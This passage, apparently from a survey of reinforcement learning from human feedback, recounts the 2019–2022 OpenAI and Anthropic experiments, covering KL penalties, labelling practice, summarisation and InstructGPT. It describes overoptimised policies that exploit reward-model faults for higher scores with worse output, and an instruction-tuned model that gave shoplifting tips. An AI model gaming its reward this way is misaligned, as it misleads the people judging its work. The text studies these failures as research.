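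The equivalence is exact, so the dispute is mostly about which description is more useful. The Bayesian description helps to separate the problem that π* may be a bad target, because the reward is wrong, from the problem that training may not reach it. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little guidance on practical settings such as β, and that it doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in another group's experiments.

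The penalty also does not guarantee varied output. Every continuation that ρ could write keeps some probability under π*, but this can be tiny. In the example, lowering β to 0.25 would give the happy continuation a probability of 99.7%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that under common settings, including a small β, the target itself tends to be concentrated, so a policy that loses its variety may be optimising the objective correctly.

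*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that mark an answer only as valid or invalid, and predicts a further problem when the network cannot represent the target exactly. If β is small enough, then among the policies that the network can represent, one with a higher share of valid answers scores higher than one with a lower share, even if it keeps repeating a few of them. A larger β strengthens the penalty, which, according to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), preserves diversity and helps a capable base model on new problems but can keep a weak one from changing enough.

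### Setting the strength of the penalty

Choosing β in advance was awkward because, as Ziegler and colleagues found, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. A policy that gets a higher reward than another but has also moved further from ρ may just be further along the frontier rather than better trained.

For some experiments they therefore chose the KL divergence they wanted and let a controller find β. After each batch, it measures how far the current KL divergence is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and cuts this error off at plus or minus 0.2. It then updates β:

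new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 20 nats the error would be 1, but the cut-off reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At 5 nats, β falls by 2%. The cut-off stops one odd batch from changing β sharply. The controller is still quick enough, because at 2% a batch β doubles in 35 batches, and a run had nearly 2,000.

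The paper gives targets of 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Hugging Face's reconstruction lists a target of 6 for both, with β starting at 0.15. For summaries the researchers mostly kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

Small differences in software can also move the policy further than intended, even when the objective is the same. Hugging Face closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks, but only after tracking down a difference in Adam, the algorithm that turns computed gradients into changes to the network. The version in PyTorch, a software library, takes larger steps early in training than the version in OpenAI's code. In one run with PyTorch's version and a larger GPT-2 model, the policy for happy continuations moved 17.5 nats, nearly three times the target.

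*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most modern implementations use a fixed penalty rather than a controller of this kind. The strength of the penalty still needs tuning. When Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for InstructGPT in 2022, people rated models trained with β at 0 and at 2 poorly, and the best results came at about 0.01 to 0.02. These values can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because InstructGPT's answers were longer and its rewards came from a different model.

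### Testing the method against a known reward

When people are the source of the reward, nobody can check how well the policy has maximised what they want, because there is no formula for it. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the labeller. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and defined the true reward as the log odds that a text was positive. The simulated labeller always chose whichever of the four continuations had the highest true reward. They trained the reward model only on these choices, as they would with a human labeller.

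The researchers then compared policies trained on the reward model with policies trained directly on the classifier's score, which was the true reward. They used a smaller GPT-2 (124 million parameters), a target of 8 nats and five random seeds. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policies trained on the reward model reached nearly the same true reward as those trained directly on it. Early in training, the reward model sometimes led to faster progress than the true reward.

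This is good evidence that choices alone carry enough information to recover a fairly complicated reward. It is weaker evidence of how many labels people would have to provide. The simulated labeller was always accurate and consistent, while the researchers often disagreed about which of four texts was best. But people's idea of a happy sentence might be easier for a language model to learn than the quirks of a review classifier.

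Because the true reward was known, the researchers could also plot the frontier and see how close training came to it. They sampled many continuations from ρ and reweighted them by exp(r/β), which approximates π* without training. They repeated this for many values of β and plotted reward against KL divergence. After two million continuations, the length of the main experiments, the trained policies were still well below the frontier at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap, so the 2019 policies were limited partly by training time.

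The estimate works only fairly close to ρ, because the number of samples it needs grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence, from thousands at 8 nats to hundreds of millions at 20 nats. The trained policies kept gaining reward beyond the range where it was practical to compute the estimate, while their text became less natural. This experiment plots the true reward, whereas an experiment with human labels can plot only the reward model's score, which overoptimisation can inflate.

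### Collecting labels before or during training

In the basic method, the reference model generates all four continuations, and labelling finishes before the policy starts to train. Ziegler and colleagues call this offline data collection. Christiano and colleagues had kept collecting comparisons while their agents trained, so that they could update the reward model as the agents' behaviour changed. In online data collection for text, labellers likewise keep judging new text from the current policy, and the researchers keep retraining the reward model on those judgements.

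The schedule for new labels was heaviest at the start, when the policy changes fastest. If N₀ is the number of labels before training, N the final number and t the share of training completed, the number required at any moment was:

N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − t)²)

Labellers had to supply three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point of training. If they fell behind, the policy's training paused until they caught up. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts, starting each time from the reference model with a newly initialised last layer.

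Collecting labels online made no visible difference to style. People preferred the offline model's continuations to the online model's 50% of the time when the target style was happy and 48% of the time when it was descriptive. For summaries, they preferred the online model on 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The tasks plausibly differ because a base model has already learned much of what makes a sentence cheerful, so training it to write that way takes only a few labels, whereas judging a summary requires checking it against a source.

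The evidence for summaries is weaker than these percentages suggest. Results varied a lot between training runs, and repeating the runs with human labellers was expensive. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the online model's advantage in ROUGE scores on news articles might be largely noise. The human comparisons used the same trained models, so the same doubt applies to them.

The researchers also came to regret running labelling, reward training and policy training all at once, because a bug in any of them stopped the rest. Quality control suffered most, because by the time they identified a careless labeller, that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model. They recommended collecting a batch of labels on the reference model's text, training the reward model and freezing it, training the policy, and then collecting the next batch of labels on the new policy's text.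 This still updates the reward model, but leaves time to check each batch of labels first.

Cost remains an argument for offline labels. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that collecting labels during training lets researchers cover the text that high-quality policies produce, but costs more because each run needs its own labels. The paper instead proposes training the reward model to be pessimistic, so that a policy can maximise it without a KL penalty. In tests on film reviews and Reddit summaries with fairly small models, this did as well as or better than several standard methods.

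Papers also use "online" to mean that the policy writes new text during training and a reward model scores it, which can make their findings look more relevant to labelling than they are. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, uses the word this way when it summarises a theoretical result that offline methods such as DPO need data covering everything the policy might write, while online methods such as PPO can manage with partial coverage. Even the offline runs of 2019 were online in this sense, since only their labels were collected beforehand.

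*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that a model trained with DPO sometimes improved more from answers written by a different model than from its own. The quality and diversity of the answers also mattered, so a mismatch between the labelled text and the policy's text can't fully explain when new labels help.

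## What did the first experiments on style and summaries find?

After their test with a simulated labeller, Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on the choices of people hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. For style, 5,000 choices were enough. For summaries they collected up to 60,000, and the resulting model mostly copied sentences from the text it was supposed to summarise. Labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people.

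### Style from 5,000 choices

Labellers chose among the four continuations using written instructions only a few lines long. For the descriptive style, they were asked to count physical details and ignore abstract facts. They also studied about 50 comparisons that the researchers had made, so the instructions don't fully define what the model learned.

The researchers tested the models on 1,024 extracts that they had not used in training. Three labellers compared two continuations from the fine-tuned model with two from the model before preference training, and the majority decided which model won. The fine-tuned model won 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on more choices made little difference, as models trained on 20,000 choices won only 52% and 53% of comparisons with those trained on 5,000.

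Training on human labels also worked better than training on an existing measure of happiness, the score from the researchers' Amazon review classifier. The policy trained on that score lost to the one trained on people's choices in 77% of extracts, and some of its continuations sound like product reviews. In one scene a woman rises to her feet "as calmly as possible", and the policy continues, "I love this. I love this whole room."

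The policy trained on people's choices often made characters smile. The paper prints nine of its happy continuations, three for each of three extracts, and seven of them contain a smile. In one extract, three people walk up to a police officer's desk, and he smiles in all three continuations. Nine examples are too few to measure the habit, but it fits the task, because adding a smile is a quick way to make 24 tokens happier. Labellers also judged one extract at a time, so they could not object to smiles recurring across stories.

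Differences between training runs make these results uncertain too. The researchers couldn't estimate the size of those differences, so they left error bars off their chart. One descriptive model trained on 2,500 choices did badly, which they attributed to chance rather than the number of labels.

### Summaries that copy

Ziegler and colleagues used two collections of text for summaries. One contains news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which Paulus and colleagues had used earlier. The other, called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), contains Reddit posts with their writers' own summaries. The model read up to 500 tokens and wrote up to 75. Labellers chose the best of four summaries. Their instructions described a good summary as useful, accurate on the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as containing information that wasn't in the text.

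The researchers compared the model trained on 60,000 labels with several alternatives. One was a supervised model trained to imitate the human summaries. Another started from that supervised model and was then trained on 60,000 labels. The simplest, lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the text. The table gives the first model's win rate against each alternative, based on 1,024 texts from each collection and the majority vote of three labellers.

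| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| Human summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences | 45% | 40% |

A model of this size was unlikely to summarise better than people 96% of the time, and the researchers called the result "worrisome". The model also lost to a rule that needs no training. Some of the other comparisons were erratic. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels won 79% of the time against one trained on 15,000, but only 40% against one trained on 30,000.

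The researchers then found that the model had copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries word for word from the post, and 98% of those in its news summaries from the article. Nothing in the model's design encouraged this, whereas some earlier summarisers had a special mechanism for copying. The model that began with supervised training copied far less, 6% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 30% in its news summaries.

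The copying was somewhat selective. The 60,000-label model began its summary with the first three words of the text for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles. These rates were only 0.2% for posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" and 1.4% for articles that opened with a label such as "Winner:". GPT-2 without fine-tuning also skipped such openings, so the model may not have learned to do this from the labellers.

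### Why labellers chose the copies

The simplest explanation for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers read 30 summaries from each model for each collection and counted how many contained only statements supported by the text.

| Model | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
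| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 60,000 labels only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased often swapped people's names or combined parts of different sentences into a false statement. A sentence copied whole from an article is usually accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. GPT-2 copied occasionally before any fine-tuning, and its copies were accurate, so labellers chose them and training made copying more common. On this account, the labellers were following their instructions.

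Labellers also preferred a text's first three sentences to the human summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Accuracy doesn't explain this preference. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected that labellers were saving time by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Labellers can spot a copied sentence in a few seconds, but they have to read the text properly to judge whether a summary captures its point.

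Neither explanation excludes the other, and nobody recorded how the labellers made their choices. Some of the human summaries were also poor, so labellers could have preferred three sentences copied from a post without relying on a shortcut. One Reddit user, for example, summarised a long and heartfelt post about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

### How often people agreed

About 5% of the comparisons went to five labellers each. For each of two tasks, two researchers each labelled the same 100 of these comparisons. The table shows how often two people picked the same text as the best of four.

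| Who is compared | Happy style | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

Even the researchers disagreed on nearly four comparisons in ten. They attributed this partly to the task, because every summary might have some fault and a labeller had to decide, for instance, whether leaving out a key point was worse than repeating one. They suggested asking labellers to describe a problem with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worse might still agree that both are real.

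If labellers had wanted the same thing as the researchers and simply made more careless mistakes, two labellers would agree less often than a labeller and a researcher, because both labellers would be making those mistakes. The figures for happy style fit this pattern. For Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard that the researchers did not, such as a liking for copied text. If so, collecting more labels and averaging them would not have helped, because averaging removes individual mistakes but not a shared standard. This evidence is weak, because the gap is only one percentage point after allowing for the margins of error, and the summaries in this test came from GPT-2 before preference training.

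Scale's quality checks were also poorly suited to catching a shared habit. It mixed in comparisons that several trusted labellers had agreed on, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. A freelancer who used a shortcut could pass if it led to the same answers. The test comparisons also used text from GPT-2 before fine-tuning, so as the policy changed, they became easier to tell apart from the real work.

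In the run with the reversed sign, described in the previous section, the labels were sound, but the faulty code trained the policy to write the explicit text that labellers had rejected. The labellers saw page after page of obscene text but had no way to stop the run while the researchers slept. Ziegler and colleagues proposed giving labellers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

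### Working more closely with labellers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to bring labellers' judgements closer to their own. They compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few labellers before writing instructions for the rest. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style.

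According to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the project hired about 80 contractors to judge summaries. It paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which removed one reason to hurry. During paid training, new labellers sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

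Labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they understood. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already known the story, and it made them read for meaning rather than just look for copied sentences. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

The researchers continued to monitor labellers throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labellers where they differed. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room, and some had video calls with the researchers. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers. They also included comparisons between human summaries and a supervised model's summaries in most batches, to detect gradual changes in standards. The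 share of labellers preferring each stayed about the same.

In 2020, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2) on a set of comparisons where researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (± 4). These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because people agree by chance more often with two options than with four. The gap between labellers and researchers is a fairer comparison. In 2019, a labeller matched a researcher on Reddit summaries far less often than another researcher did, but by 2020 this gap had disappeared, at least on this set. Across all the training data, labellers' agreement with researchers averaged about 73%.

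Some disagreement remained because the choices were hard. In one post, a woman fears that trying on wedding dresses will make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned the dresses and the bridal party, but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try dresses on. The other was accurate but covered only the crying and the offence. Four labellers chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons with one another.

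### Results on Reddit posts

The new policies were GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate Reddit users' summaries, and the resulting supervised model served as the reference for the KL penalty. They used about 65,000 comparisons in all and limited summaries to 48 tokens.

Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large and about 70% for the larger policy. These win rates are lower than the 96% of 2019 but more believable, because the labellers' standards were now close to the researchers' and the human summaries were better. The researchers had removed any human summary shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48, which excluded the seven-word summaries.

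Length accounts for part of the improvement. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the length limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts labellers' choices from each summary's length and the system that wrote it, then calculated the win rate for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered the larger policy's win rate from 70% to 65%. Length also explained about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

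People on Reddit write these summaries casually, and a skilled writer with clear instructions would do better, so beating them doesn't mean that the policy had reached human ability. Labellers gave the larger policy's summaries 7 out of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries and 20% for the supervised model's. The policy improved most on coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes, but it still made factual mistakes.

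The comparison with supervised training was also uneven. The preference labels took thousands of hours of work, but the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written. If the same labellers had spent those hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, the gap might have been smaller. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said they couldn't afford to test it.

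### News articles and the copying puzzle

The researchers next tested the Reddit-trained policies on news articles, without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The larger policy averaged 5.25, compared with 4.41 for a supervised model trained on the same Reddit posts. A model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.4, and the human summaries scored 5.54. About two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, so the policy had learned something about summarising that carried over to quite different material.

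OpenAI reported that the policy would beat the human news summaries if their lengths were equal. The policy's summaries averaged 175 characters and rarely differed much from that, while the human ones averaged 314. The claim therefore extrapolates, assuming that the policy could write summaries nearly twice as long and that their ratings would keep rising with length at the same rate.

The first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, higher than any of these models and higher than the human summaries. To find out why, the researchers studied 20 cases in which labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points above the human summary, and they agreed with the labellers. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, probably because news sites write their highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, which the collection doesn't include. In 10, the human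 summary contained information that wasn't in the article. The opening sentences were also about 50% longer, and adjusting for length reduced their score to 5.68, only slightly above the human summaries.

These findings weaken the case against the 2019 labellers, at least for news. Some of their preference for copied openings was probably sound judgement, because reporters usually put the main facts first and the opening is often a fair summary. Many Reddit posts start with background about the writer instead. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own labellers rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts, whereas the 2019 labellers had preferred the first three sentences to the human summary almost every time. The suspicion that the 2019 labellers took a shortcut is therefore strongest for Reddit, although the human summaries in the later study were also better.

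### How much of the improvement came from better labelling

The new policies no longer relied on copying whole sentences. By one measure, which compares pairs of neighbouring words, the larger policy's summaries overlapped with the original post by 46% and the smaller one's by 53%, compared with about 49% for the supervised models. Preference training had not changed the overlap much in either direction.

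Better labelling can't fully explain the improvement, because much else had changed. The models were up to nine times larger. They had also been trained on human summaries first. In 2019 that step alone had cut the share of copied sentences in Reddit summaries from 71% to 6%, but the paraphrases were often false and labellers rejected them. Larger models may have paraphrased accurately enough for careful labellers to reward the result. Nobody trained the 2020 models on labels collected in the 2019 way, which would have separated these causes.

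The strongest evidence for better labelling is the agreement between labellers and researchers, since it doesn't depend on the policy. Removing random mistakes seems to have mattered less. Dropping labels that labellers were unsure about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out labellers who agreed less often with the researchers didn't help. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually spent the money on new comparisons instead. Their close contact with labellers was aimed at mistaken standards that most labellers shared, which a reward model can't average out over thousands of labels the way it can scattered mistakes.

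The researchers' own standard then became the target, which is reasonable for Reddit summaries but harder to defend for questions where people's values differ. OpenAI noted that the method can train a model towards a well-defined goal but cannot determine what that goal should be. It recommended hiring labellers from the groups a model will affect, rather than treating researchers' opinions as the gold standard. In this project, the researchers did not ask the people who wrote the posts what they wanted from a summary.

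### Pushing the policy too far

The reward model made few obvious mistakes on ordinary summaries. When someone edited a summary to reverse people's roles, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. But it had some biases. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. The smaller reward model often gave a higher score to summaries that ended with "What should I do?", even for posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. This was probably because requests for advice were common in the training posts.

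Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when a policy exploits such faults. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human ones. Moderate training improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries.

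In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to start gymnastics. An overoptimised policy began its summary, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continued with insults and misspellings. The general subject is still recognisable, but no careful labeller would choose this over a plain sentence.

To optimise a score without training the policy, the researchers generated many summaries of a post and kept the highest-scoring one. When they chose by ROUGE, quality stopped improving earlier, and at a much lower level, than when they chose by the reward model. On summaries from the preference-trained policy, ROUGE agreed with labellers only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward model agreed with them 62% of the time.

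Careful labelling of ordinary summaries can't prevent overoptimisation by itself, because the faults appear in text that nobody has labelled. The researchers also collected more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries written by policies trained against the earlier reward model, and used them to train the final reward model. The final policies stayed fairly close to the reference model, at 14 and 18 nats, while one of the badly overoptimised policies had reached 250. The published test used the earlier reward model, so it's unclear how much further a policy trained against the final one could have moved from the reference model before its summaries got worse.

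## How was the method extended from single tasks to general instructions?

A reward model for summaries has to score only one kind of answer. OpenAI's customers also asked GPT-3 for adverts, rap lyrics, baby names and explanations of computer code. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on requests as varied as these, so a single reward model had to score the answers to all of them.

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try out OpenAI's models. Whenever customers switched to an early InstructGPT model, they saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers kept at most 200 prompts per customer and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they hadn't used in training. People rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions, so labellers had to make up prompts for training the first InstructGPT model.

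### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

About 40 contractors did the labelling. In the first stage, they wrote example answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. The researchers trained a supervised model by having GPT-3 imitate these answers. After one pass through the data, the model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, but people preferred its answers after more training, so the researchers continued for 16 passes. The policy started from a similar model trained for only two passes.

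In the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from every pair in a ranking. For each prompt x, the loss is:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of ln σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ), over all pairs

Here w is the higher-ranked answer in a pair, l is the lower-ranked one, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. If a labeller ranks four answers and the reward model gives them rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same order, the loss is 0.21. If the reward model swaps the top two rewards, the loss rises to 0.37, and if it gives all four answers the same reward, the loss is 0.69. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a prompt with nine answers the same weight as a prompt with four.

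The researchers processed all the pairs of answers to a prompt together. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because the same answer could appear in as many as eight pairs. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, since training a 175-billion-parameter one was sometimes unstable.

The third stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and needed no new labels. PPO trained the policy on the reward model's scores, with the supervised model as the reference for the KL penalty. In early runs, this training made the policy worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. To limit the damage, the researchers added a term to the objective and called the new version PPO-ptx:

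average of R(x, y) + γ × average of ln π(t)

As in the 2019 method, R is the reward minus the KL penalty, here averaged over customers' prompts x and the policy's answers y. The second average covers passages t from GPT-3's original training text, so the objective also rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight passages for every answer the policy wrote. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

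### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time (± 3 percentage points) when both models had 175 billion parameters.

GPT-3 did better with worked examples at the start of the prompt, but people still preferred InstructGPT's outputs 71% of the time (± 4). To find good examples, two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out prompts on GPT-3, competing for the highest score from the reward model.

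The test prompts came from people using InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of public datasets rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The public datasets mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and short questions. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT was trained on the kinds of request used in the test, so the result reflects the choice of training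 prompts as much as learning from preferences.

### Attempting the right task and obeying constraints

A win rate doesn't show why people prefer a model's answers. Labellers therefore also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the correct instruction or task and whether it satisfied the constraints in the prompt, such as a length limit. About 26% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained a constraint.

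According to these records, the models trained with PPO attempted the right task and obeyed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3. This is better evidence of users' control over the model than a general preference, because an answer can win a comparison by being longer or more polite. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody changed a constraint to see whether the answer changed with it. The researchers also had to pool models of different sizes to get enough data.

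InstructGPT had more trouble with prompts that combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or that specified a number of sentences. When it was asked in Swedish for a story about a frog, it wrote one mostly in English. When asked to turn a recipe into a shopping list, it began with baking instructions and then listed a pound of beef, although the recipe gave no amount.

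Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the labels. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, perhaps because few training prompts contained them. For example, when asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

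### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

InstructGPT made up information less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a text, labellers found invented content in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

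InstructGPT followed instructions more reliably than GPT-3, whether the prompt asked for respectful or offensive text. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation of a text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that request the difference disappeared. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic, with an average score of 0.40 from an automatic toxicity classifier, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

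The researchers found no improvement in bias, which they measured by comparing the probabilities the model gave to paired sentences that differ only in, say, a person's gender. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful made the differences in probability larger.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

InstructGPT learned mostly the preferences of its labellers and of Ouyang and colleagues. The researchers influenced the labels first through hiring. They asked candidates to rank answers and flag sensitive text, and favoured those who agreed with them about 75% of the time or more. They then wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room.

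The labellers' instructions on what to prioritise changed during the project. They had to put helpfulness to the user first when judging answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers prioritised helpfulness in training because teaching a model to refuse requests would have raised difficult design questions, which they left for later. As a result, InstructGPT gave tips when a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

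The labellers mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Customers also shaped the model through their prompts. They were an unusual group too, because most had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Customers also don't always want what their own users want. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its site as long as possible.

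To check whether the model had learned only the tastes of its own labellers, the researchers hired others from the same suppliers who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. These new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4% for people whose labels they had learned from.

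These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT had learned only the quirks of a few individuals, but they don't show that it satisfied users. The new labellers came from the same labour market as the original ones and were also judging answers to other people's prompts. Labellers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of test prompts, but this counts only cases where they noticed a problem. GPT-3 was also easy to beat because it often didn't attempt the task, and people with quite different tastes could agree that attempting it was better.

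OpenAI announced in January 2022 that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, the service that lets customers' software use its models. A few dozen people had therefore set a standard that affected many users who had no say in it.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Researchers at Anthropic were working on general assistants at about the same time. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar definition in their evaluation.

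In this account, a helpful model attempts the task concisely and asks for details it needs. It also questions ill-informed requests, and might suggest another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly, a very low-level programming language. An honest model gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident. It is also accurate about its own abilities, so it doesn't imply that it can book a flight when it can't. A harmless model avoids offensive language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that people and cultures disagree about what counts as harm, and that the three goals would sometimes conflict.

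Their first attempt at such an assistant used no preference labels. They began the prompt with 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, and the base model continued in the same manner. The prompt improved the model's choices on a small test of the three qualities. They doubted that prompting would be enough, because a model that imitates a humble expert may still misrepresent what it can do.

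They also tested whether models learn more from comparisons than from good examples alone. Comparisons helped a lot when answers ranged from poor to excellent, as summaries do, but made little difference when answers were either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. They measured how accurately a model picked the better answer, not how well it wrote one. Even so, the result supports OpenAI's decision to collect rankings as well as demonstrations, since most customers' requests have better and worse answers rather than a single right one.

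### Comparing answers during a conversation

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons through a chat window for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A labeller typed a message, saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Unlike OpenAI's labellers, these labellers judged answers to their own requests, so they knew what they had meant. But many invented tasks because it was their job, so they may have had no real use for the answers.

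To collect data on helpfulness, labellers asked the model for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. To collect data on harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into using abusive language or helping with a crime (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers then trained the reward model to score the less harmful reply higher. They largely let the labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

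Bai and colleagues also chose labellers differently from OpenAI. They looked for people who wrote well and held varied conversations, and didn't test whether candidates agreed with the researchers. The two groups later agreed on about 63% of comparisons, a lower rate than in OpenAI's projects. Bai and colleagues hoped a large and varied dataset would make up for this.

The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons used replies from a prompted model. For the next 52,000 helpfulness comparisons, the system usually generated 16 replies and used a reward model to choose good ones to compare. The researchers then retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week for about five weeks, and collected another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons on the new policies' replies.

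They tested whether the later comparisons were more useful by training one policy on the 44,000 comparisons from the first round and another on 44,000 drawn equally from the three rounds. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy. This is stronger evidence for collecting labels on a policy's own text than Ziegler and colleagues had in 2019, because the amount of data and the training settings were the same for both policies. The test covered only helpfulness, though, and part of the gain may have come from the replies filtered by the reward model.

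### Helpfulness against harmlessness

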